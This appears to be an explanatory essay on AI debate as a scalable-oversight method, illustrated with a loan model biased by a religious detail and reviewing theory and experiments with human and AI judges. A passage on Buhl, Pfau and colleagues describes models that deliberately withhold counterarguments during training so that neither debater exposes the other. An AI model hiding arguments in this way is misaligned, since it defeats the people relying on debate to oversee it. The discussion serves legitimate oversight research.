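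Barnes and colleagues also devised cross-examination, in which a debater can question several copies of its opponent that can't communicate with one another, and show the judge where their answers conflict. A bank could adapt this by giving application A to one copy of the loan model and application B to another, then asking each whether debts at 38 per cent of income are acceptable. If one answer is "manageable" and the other is "worrying", the judge has a comparison that a single application could not provide.

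The judge would have to see every answer for both files, because the original rules let a debater ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If a copy called the debts worrying 20 per cent of the time whatever the file said, a debater who asked ten times would get at least one such answer 89 per cent of the time.

If the bank already suspects religious bias, it can run the paired test without a debate. A debate gives one system an incentive to work out what is worth testing and the other an incentive to attack a badly designed test. This helps most when nobody at the bank knows which feature to suspect.

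### When both debaters share the bias

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, so that they are about equally strong. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. But two copies of one model also share its biases. If the temple sentence makes the defender treat a 38 per cent debt load as worrying, it will probably do the same to the challenger, which may then find nothing wrong with the refusal.

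Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, their measure is

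$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The full version uses the probabilities that models give to each option, but the idea is the same. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, $\kappa$ is about 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical answers.

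The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. This finding is relevant to debate, which the researchers left to future work, because a debate depends on one system noticing what the other has missed.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The study also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a lending decision. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that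 correlation may come from the human ratings, since a rating that was too low would make every model appear too generous.

These figures are only indirect evidence about the loan debate because they measure exam mistakes, not social bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found more direct evidence in hiring, where race and gender biases ran in the same direction across models from five companies. A bank or employer that picked its two debaters from rival companies could easily end up with the same bias on both sides.

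### A debater rewarded for finding faults

Supporters of debate can reply that a debater can attack its opponent's reasoning without disagreeing with it. Irving and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any person. Although two copies of AlphaZero evaluate positions in the same way, one can propose a move and the other can look for the best countermove.

Instructions can encourage a critic to look for flaws. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) prompts critics to point out flaws in another model's answer and deliberately does not ask whether they agree with it. According to the paper, this should increase scrutiny but will also produce some false objections.

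The reply is much stronger if the challenger can run tests. Even if the challenger also treats the debt as a concern, it can test for religious discrimination, since lending software sometimes discriminates this way and proving it would win the debate. A language model can propose biases to test for without detecting a fault in a particular decision, as one did when it proposed features for Arcuschin and colleagues' search. The number of reversals in a paired test also doesn't depend on how the challenger assesses a 38 per cent debt load.

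Using different models as debaters can also help, even if their errors overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. In a debate, a model whose correct answer would be outvoted has a chance to show why the others are wrong. The judge would still have to recognise the correct argument, since on most of these questions some model could also argue for a wrong answer.

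This reply works only if the models are actually trained with a reward for winning. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), models often abandoned correct answers after reading other models' reasoning, and telling them in the prompt that correct answers would be rewarded did not reduce these changes. A bank that instructs two chatbots to debate can't assume that they will behave like systems trained to win.

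A reward also can't make a debater test a possible cause it hasn't considered. Suppose the loan model marks down applicants who write dates in an unfamiliar format that is common among recent immigrants. Both debaters may overlook the date format, and the judge would then hear only about debt.

More troublingly, a debater might know a good argument and never use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses models that avoid certain counterarguments during training to keep people from learning about them. Training can reward only the arguments that a model tries, so such a model might never learn to use the ones it withholds. If both debaters behaved this way, neither would expose the other. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to guarantee against this, although it suggests several methods to try. This concern is about future models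 with goals of their own, and debaters could fail to mention the bank's bias without any such strategy.

### Experiments on finding a biased decision

Few experiments have tested whether a debater or critic can find a biased decision. Irving and colleagues called for tests on fairness and bias in 2018, but most later work on debate has used questions with known answers, which are easier to score.

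*Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes software that constructs a formal debate about whether a classifier is biased against a particular person, based on its decisions about similar people. If 90 per cent of the similar men and 60 per cent of the similar women get a favourable decision, the argument that women are at a disadvantage starts with a strength of 0.3 under one of the paper's scoring rules, which uses the difference between the two rates. Counterarguments weaken it if the comparison group is too small, contains too few men or too few women, or leaves out people who fall between those it includes. The last counterargument makes it harder to choose a group that gives the desired result.

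The researchers tried this on three deliberately biased classifiers, including one that rejected every woman. With 50 similar people for comparison, the method was right in at least 95 per cent of cases, and with 100 it made no errors. However, a formula picked the winner, so the experiment did not test whether a person would have followed the arguments. The planted biases were also far larger than those that Arcuschin and colleagues found. If 100 similar people were split evenly between two groups with approval rates near 70 per cent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about nine points, so a four-point bias could not be reliably detected.

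In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested discussion without an adversary. Groups of three models discussed whether people in one public dataset had a high income and whether people in another would repay a loan, usually until all three agreed. One of the study's several measures of bias was the gap in accuracy between predictions about men and predictions about women. After discussion, the group's gap was typically smaller than a single member's, by 3 per cent on the income data and 8 per cent on the credit data. But in the worst 5 per cent of comparisons, it was at least 38 per cent larger on the income data and at least 45 per cent larger on the credit data.

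In one group, the members had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points individually and 13.3 or 13.6 together, depending on the discussion format. The test included only 488 people, so the increase could be chance. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) offers a possible explanation for larger increases. In its mathematical model, a group develops a collective bias once its members' tendency to conform passes a threshold. A zero-sum reward should discourage conformity, because a debater that agrees with a false claim gives up a chance to win. However, neither study tested debaters trained with such a reward.

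## Arguments too long for the judge to check

A debater can know that its opponent is wrong and still lose because it can't say where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano saw this in experiments with human debaters, which they reported in *Debate update* (2020). People defending wrong answers to physics problems could often break a false conclusion into so many plausible steps that the honest debater couldn't tell which one was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them. Theorists have since found protocols that avoid the problem, but only for certain kinds of argument.

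### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument that works only if every step is right. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Settling each step takes a long further exchange, so the judge has time for only five.

If the honest debater could name the wrong step, one check would decide the debate. Because it can't, it can do no better than choosing steps at random, and five checks will find the flaw 5 per cent of the time. The judge would need 50 checks for an even chance of finding it.

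The judge also learns very little from five successful checks, because a sound argument always passes them and this flawed one passes them 95 per cent of the time. A judge who at first thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed should end up only about 51 per cent sure that it is sound.

The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because many true conclusions need long arguments too. A judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only 37 per cent sure that all of them hold. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about physics problems, and each already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

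### How a debater can hide a flaw it can't find

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly prove that such a number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number $X$ and none above it, choosing $X$ so that both claims seem equally doubtful. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. If it could reliably say which, it could keep narrowing the range until it had factored the number.

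The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint, that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. In this example the judge could probably reject this claim, since the honest debater could explain that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. Barnes and Christiano found no similar clue to help the judge in the physics arguments.

They also give a method that works in formal logic. To defend a false statement $F$, the debater picks an unrelated statement $A$ that both sides think is 50 per cent likely to be true. It then claims that $A$ is true and that if $A$ is true, so is $F$. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but knowing which requires knowing whether $A$ is true. The debater can split each claim again in the same way with a new uncertain statement. After $k$ rounds there are $2^k$ claims (128 after seven rounds), and each has a $1/2^k$ chance of being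 the false one.

An expert can often tell that such an argument is wrong, but a layperson may not be able to check the expert's reasons. A physicist might distrust an approach because similar ones have gone wrong in many earlier problems. That experience can justify the physicist's confidence without providing a short argument that would convince the judge.

### A biased refusal with a long justification

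In the loan example, the defender could support refusing application B with 100 estimates of factors such as job security and household costs. Together, the estimates put the applicant just over the bank's risk limit. One is too high because the temple sentence influenced it, and correcting it would bring the applicant under the limit.

The challenger removes the sentence, reruns the loan model and gets an approval. This is good reason to suspect the original assessment, but it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Comparing the two assessments may not help if the model writes each one from scratch and dozens of estimates differ. The defender can also reply that the approval was the mistake. A loan officer who can check only five estimates will probably find nothing wrong with the refusal.

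The bank can avoid this problem by asking whether religion affected the decision, since repeated paired tests can show whether it did without anyone reading the assessment. The bank still needs another way to decide whether B deserves the loan.

Bias can also be spread across so many steps that nobody can find a wrong one. If the temple sentence raised each of 100 yearly cost estimates by $10, it would add $1,000 to the total, and an officer who checked every estimate might still accept them all.

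### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need to search for the flaw one level at a time. In its simplest form, their protocol has three steps:

1. One debater writes out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge.
2. Its opponent points to one step and says that it is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, and the verdict on it decides the debate.

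If solving a problem takes $T$ steps, the honest side can win with roughly $T\log T$ steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. In the paper's example of a model drafting a contract, a person would have to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences.

Another version allows for human answers that vary by chance. The debater predicts the probability that a person would agree with each step, and its opponent can challenge that prediction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer check their main theorem for this case.

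These results assume that the debaters can predict human judgments and write out the whole argument in a form people could check. If the challenger could assess each of the 100 steps, it would find the flaw. An obfuscated argument is a problem because the challenger can't assess every step.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post, explains why writing out the whole argument may be impractical. A model may solve a problem with learned shortcuts that people can't check directly. If it uses 1,000 shortcuts and each takes 1,000 steps to justify to a person, the full argument has a million steps. The debaters could instead list the 1,000 shortcuts, choose one to dispute and write out only its justification, for a total of 2,000 steps. But the challenger would have to know which shortcut to dispute, so the original difficulty would return.

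The post suggests letting the challenger set related problems whose answers it already knows. In the factoring example, it could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask its opponent to find them. If the opponent failed, that would suggest it has no basis for its claims about factors. This works for only some kinds of problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) aims for savings like those of doubly-efficient debate with a single system and no opponent.

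### How little the judge has to read

A judge may need to read remarkably little of a debate if the debaters are good enough. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays perfectly. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and the count includes bits from both the question and the debate. If $s$ basic logical operations are enough to compute the answer to a yes-or-no question $f$, then

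$$DQC(f)\le\log_2 s+3$$

One debater writes down the result of every operation in a computation, and the other names an operation that it says is wrong. The judge reads that name, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits for a computation with $s$ operations, and then three more bits for the operation's result and its two inputs. For a computation with 1,048,576 operations, the judge reads 23 bits, and doubling the number of operations adds one more bit.

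They identify the problems that debate can efficiently settle as the class PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE, the class from the 2018 analysis of debate, with a limited amount of extra information allowed for each input size. Their main theorem shows that these are exactly the problems for which the number of bits the judge must read grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input requires reading at least $\log_2 n$ bits.

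In the example, 20 of the 23 bits only identify the operation for the judge to check. The judge checks just that operation, so a longer argument doesn't have to mean more human judgments.

However, the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, so its honest debater can always find the mistake. In the 100-step argument, seven bits are enough to direct the judge to step 73, but a real honest debater doesn't know that the flaw is there.

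### Giving each step a probability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve the opponent of having to locate the flaw. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
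4. The prover breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's error, with a bigger reward for a bigger error, and loses points if it gets the direction wrong. It also gets a small opening reward that depends on whether the estimator agrees with its answer.

In the 100-step argument, the estimator can say that the conclusion is false and that the flaw is equally likely to be in any step. It therefore gives each step a probability of 0.99. Suppose the prover picks a step at random, says that 0.99 is too low, and a person settles the matter. If the step is right, the prover gains 0.01. If it is the flawed one, the prover loses 0.99. On average, the prover gains

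$$0.99\times0.01-0.01\times0.99=0$$

The prover can gain an advantage only if it knows something about the flaw's location that the estimator's probabilities don't reflect, and in an obfuscated argument it has no such knowledge.

Real debates need several rounds, and an estimator might lie at the start and correct itself later. The protocol therefore also rewards the prover for predicting inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities from one round to the next. These rewards grow as the debate goes on, so an estimator caught in a later round loses more than it gained by lying earlier.

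Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward roughly in line with how often it answers correctly. This estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover if each round has few subclaims, but the required computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. The simple 100-step example doesn't need this general method.

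The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find it. The procedure that constructs the estimator requires the true answers, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown. Because the estimator has to respond to a particular prover, the paper recommends updating it several times for every update to the prover. The guarantee holds only on average across many questions, so the prover could still gain from a wrong answer to a particular one.

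### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

An estimator could give the same answers when all 100 steps are right. An honest prover would pick any step and correctly say that 0.99 is too low, but would gain only 0.01, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. The estimator can therefore defeat a sound argument for a very small penalty by being slightly wrong about every step.

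Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can cause only small errors in the probability of its conclusion. Let $p_i$ be the correct probability of subclaim $i$ and $\hat p_i$ the estimate. Let $P$ and $\hat P$ be the corresponding probabilities of the conclusion. The argument is stable to degree $\rho$ if

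$$|\hat p_i-p_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\quad\text{implies}\quad|\hat P-P|\le\rho\varepsilon$$

A smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. This definition comes from a later revision of the paper. The original was stricter and required $\rho$ to be below 1.

For an argument whose 100 steps must all hold, $\rho$ is 100, because errors of 0.01 in every step can change the conclusion's probability from 1 to 0. An argument that rests on a majority of published studies can be far more stable. If two thirds of the studies support the conclusion, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to change sides to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4.

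The honest prover must also be able to give the right answer to every subclaim it might have to defend. If it can, and its argument is stable enough, it can earn a positive reward against any estimator. Without stability, a sound argument may lose, but the guarantee against dishonest provers still holds. The protocol thus protects the judge from the flawed 100-step argument partly by making it hard to win with a sound argument of the same form.

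### Choosing a step at random

A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaces the probability estimates with a simpler rule. One debater breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. Its opponent calculates $\rho$, the sensitivity of the conclusion to mistakes in those subclaims. If $\rho$ exceeds a limit set in advance, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with weights calculated from the structure of the argument. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, and the judge checks only the final subclaim.

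The opponent doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, but at most 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 subclaims must then be false, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a 26 per cent chance of finding a false one. If the debater had said 50 of 99, the majority could depend on a single false subclaim, which a random pick would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding.

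For a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims, the paper proves that

$$P(\text{a wrong answer loses})\ge\frac{1}{\rho^d}$$

With $\rho=4$ and three levels, one debate has at least a one in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer. Running the debate about 190 times would catch it with 95 per cent probability. By comparison, an argument with three levels and 99 subclaims at each split would have 970,299 claims at the bottom. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. An honest debater always wins if it has a stable enough argument and can answer the subclaims.

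The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them or predicting them one at a time. Let $m$ be the number of final claims that the opponent and judge must settle between them, and let $\delta$ be the highest acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. For a debate in which every split has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and the final claims are all different,

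$$m\ge(1-2\delta)\rho^d$$

For the 100-step argument, $\rho=100$ and $d=1$. To be right 95 per cent of the time, the opponent and judge would have to settle at least 90 of the 100 steps. This limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, because it reduces the judge's work by having the opponent check the steps.

### Whether the evidence is independent

Stable arguments are useful only if debaters can find them. The original version of the prover-estimator paper showed how to construct a stable argument by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. If each piece is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 11 pieces will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time.

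The protocol can't check whether the errors are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by an independent learner, considers the case where the same flaw makes all the pieces fail together 10 per cent of the time. The majority then also fails 10 per cent of the time, even with a thousand pieces. Each piece looks as reliable as it would if the errors were independent, so checking them individually wouldn't reveal the problem.

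Weaker connections matter too. If the errors in $n$ pieces of evidence have a correlation of $r$, the average of their votes varies as much as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent pieces. With a correlation of only 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces by this measure. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of typical résumé-rating models from different companies. At that level, any number of ratings would be worth only about one and a half independent ones.

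Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in the prover-estimator paper, writing that independence "must be established via other means" and leaving open how to do this in general. They also pointed out that the limitation affects safety. An unstable argument may only cause an honest prover to lose, but a majority vote over related pieces of evidence can support a false conclusion. The judge therefore has to know something about where the evidence came from.

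The post on correlated evidence suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover and distrusting the vote if the correlation is too high. This requires a record of past debates, and a dishonest prover could behave well until it had built a good one.

In the loan example, the defender might offer 11 separate assessments of application B and point out that nine favour refusal. If the same model wrote all 11 from the same file, the temple sentence could have influenced every one. The bank could test this by removing the sentence and having the model write new assessments. If most of those favoured approval, the original assessments shared a bias. But the bank would first have to suspect the sentence, and the nine-to-two split gives it no reason to.

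## Experiments on debate with human judges

The proofs about debate assume a reliable judge, so researchers have tested debate with human judges. Judges have usually been more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer. This advantage shrinks or disappears when debate is compared with stronger alternatives. None of these experiments asked judges to find a bias in a model's reasoning.

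### Early experiments with written passages

Some of the earliest tests used difficult questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges read both and had limited time to scan the passage. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate.

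In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the researchers hired professional writers to add rebuttals to a single exchange of arguments. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, with access to the passage and some quotations from it. They chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time without any arguments, 72.8 per cent after reading an argument for each side, and 72.2 per cent after also reading the rebuttals. These differences were not significant, and neither were those under a new scoring rule that encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure. Weak writing is not an obvious explanation, because annotators who checked a sample of the arguments rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

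In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the passage from the judge and got a better result. Their 19 participants, mostly student debaters, took turns debating and judging questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote short extracts, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew the words were genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round.

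Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates, compared with 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = .04). The debates were also about a third shorter. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right after 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges still reached the right answer in 87 per cent of the consultancies where it did so, compared with 60 per cent when the consultant was human. Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that debate becomes more useful as debaters become more skilled. They may be right, but a comparison of student debaters with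 one 2023 model is weak evidence for a trend. The researchers also began the consultancies about four months after the debates, so the two sets of sessions differed in more than format.

Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in the same kind of hidden-text task. Their human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

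### Why a hidden text favours debate

A judge who can't read the story starts with almost no information. In 91 per cent of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45 and 55 per cent. Almost any genuine quotation helps such a judge, who also has no earlier opinion to give up.

Hiding the text also makes consultancy unusually difficult for the judge. A consultant who defends a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, and the judge can't look for it. In a debate, the opponent can quote it. Part of the measured advantage of debate therefore comes from giving the judge a second source of quotations.

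Parrish and colleagues' judges could look at the passage themselves and were right three quarters of the time without help, so they had less to learn from the arguments. Parrish and colleagues also compared arguments with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and let judges ask questions and continue for several rounds. The studies don't contradict each other, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference in results came from hiding the text.

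Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. They also point out that when Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks with no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

In the loan example, the officer already has application B, so a debate about that file alone resembles the experiments in which judges could read the passage. If the debaters can run the loan model on altered files, they have information that the officer lacks, and the log of results is much like the highlighted quotations. The hidden-text experiments are therefore more encouraging for debate with tests than for debate about the file alone. But the story in those experiments already contained the evidence, while the bank's debaters would have to produce it by choosing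 a good test.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested judges with strong opinions or confirmation bias. Rahman and colleagues tested such judges on claims about COVID-19. From 650 candidates they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks.

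Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing reference material, and the judge could question either one. In a consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned verdict and answered the judge's questions. The judge then gave a final verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

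| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant overall and for mainstream judges, but not for sceptical judges (p = .2). Sceptics improved by 7.0 points after a debate and by 5.0 points after a consultancy, so this experiment could detect little benefit from adding the second system.

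The researchers directly tested whether debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs more than other judges, and the difference was not significant either (p = .13). Each judge took part in several sessions, so the 448 sessions are less informative than one session from each of 448 people would be.

Most of the gap among mainstream judges came from consultancies that made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, 39.5 per cent of mainstream judges' final verdicts were still correct, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. Across all sessions, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates. The opponent in a debate seems to have protected these judges from persuasive arguments for false answers, which is useful but different from correcting mistakes they already held.

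Before the debates, sceptical judges were almost as accurate as mainstream judges, at 62.0 per cent against 64.2 per cent. A person's general beliefs about COVID-19 are evidently a poor guide to whether they will judge a particular claim correctly. For example, someone who strongly favours masks might reject the true claim about cloth masks. So although the judges held different opinions, the experiment did not test a group whose opinions had led them mostly to wrong answers.

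Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than always saying 50 per cent, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

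### AI judges playing human judges

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge using personas, each with the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a human judge. After debates, these AI judges were right 77.3 per cent of the time, or 78.5 per cent if the debaters knew the persona. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8 per cent of the time, about the same as the human judges.

The personas made GPT-4o more accurate but didn't make its verdicts on debates more like people's. It agreed with the human judge in 67.9 per cent of cases without a persona and 66.1 per cent with one. Two judges who are right 70.1 and 78.5 per cent of the time would agree on about 61 per cent of true-or-false questions even if their mistakes were unrelated, which is not much lower than 66 per cent. A bank could perhaps use such a judge to check claims, but not to predict how its loan officers would react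 to a debate.

### Judges who start from a false belief

Carro and colleagues addressed the weakness in the sceptics' group by choosing questions on which a false general belief tends to produce wrong specific answers. Their paper, accepted for NeurIPS 2026, covers ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. On each topic, about half of the participants held a true general belief and half a false one.

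For example, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to accept the false statement that American policy on these aircraft in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, and to reject the true statement that it restricted an existing market. Participants chose between two such statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each took three turns of at most 100 words.

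The study had 507 participants in five conditions. In one, people judged a debate alone. In another, they interacted with a single consultant, which argued for one of the two statements. In a third, they read a debate and then answered a related question it had not covered. The remaining two conditions added a group discussion, one with other people and the other with AI models. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so nothing could carry over from an earlier session.

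Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent (38 of 92 people) to 57.6 per cent (53 of 92), with p = .028 after correction for multiple tests. With a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

This is better evidence than the COVID-19 study provides that debate can move people away from a mistaken belief, but the gain looks more impressive than it is because accuracy started so low. A debate that only left people guessing would have raised accuracy from 41 to 50 per cent. The other 7.6 points suggest that judges recognised the better argument, but they could be due to chance. If all 92 people had tossed a coin, 53 or more would still have been right about 9 per cent of the time.

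The comparison with consultancy also needs care, because people in the consultancy condition started ten points higher and had less to gain from abandoning a false belief. The final accuracies, 57.6 and 48.8 per cent, differ by nine points, a gap that could easily arise by chance with groups of this size. The improvement after debate was significant and the change after consultancy was not, but that does not by itself establish that debate was better.

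The related questions tested whether people had changed their general belief or had only learned one fact. For instance, someone who had read about 1970s policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the original question before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the related question afterwards. The increase was not significant, and the 95 per cent interval for the second figure ran from 49 to 67 per cent.

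Carro and colleagues found that people did almost equally well on the debated question and the related one, and take this as a sign that the benefit carried over. But the interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

Highly confident judges were more accurate than average. Among everyone who had read a debate about the question they later answered, including people who would go on to discuss it, accuracy was 61.3 per cent. It was 75.0 per cent among the 27.6 per cent of this group who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A bank could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, though even the confident judges were wrong one time in four.

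### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues had AI models judge the same debates. Some received no further instructions. For others, the prompt included a general belief that was true in half of the cases and false in the other half. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| AI judge | No assigned belief, before → after debate | Assigned belief, before → after debate |
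|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 52% → 51% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 54% → 61%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90%* | 52% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 50% → 60%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 53% → 54% |

Without an assigned belief, the models already answered most questions correctly, so a debate could do little to help them and might mislead them. The accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after a consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent.

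Across all assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by one percentage point, but among copies assigned a false belief, accuracy fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. Those copies became more committed to the false belief after reading a rebuttal of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in the same situation rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

These figures may reflect obedience as much as reasoning. The prompt told the models to answer from their assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have been following the first instruction without finding the argument weak. Either way, a debate format that helped people did not reliably help the models that developers might use instead of people.

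### When people choose the debaters

In the experiments so far, the judge had to see both sides, but people using a debate tool for themselves could avoid the side they dislike. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, used an eye tracker to study this in 40 people.

Participants explored eight controversial questions, such as whether humans should colonise space. For half of the questions, they used a system in which GPT-4 played several characters who debated the question. Participants could pick, edit or delete the characters. For the other half, they used a search tool that listed arguments for and against side by side. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at text that agreed or disagreed with their prior belief.

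Participants spent 52 per cent of their reading time on opposing arguments with the debate system and 54 per cent with the search tool, after adjustment for the number of characters on each side. The difference was not significant. Their opinions changed little with either system, and the amount of change did not differ significantly between the two.

Participants tended to choose debaters who agreed with them. On average, they picked about one more ally than opponent. Those who picked more opponents changed their minds more, but this may be because people who seek out opponents are more open to persuasion.

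The reading figures probably make the debate system look better than it was. The researchers excluded sessions in which a participant had looked at only one side, because these would have distorted the comparison with a search tool that always showed both. But removing every opponent from a debate is the plainest form of confirmation bias, and only the debate system allowed it.

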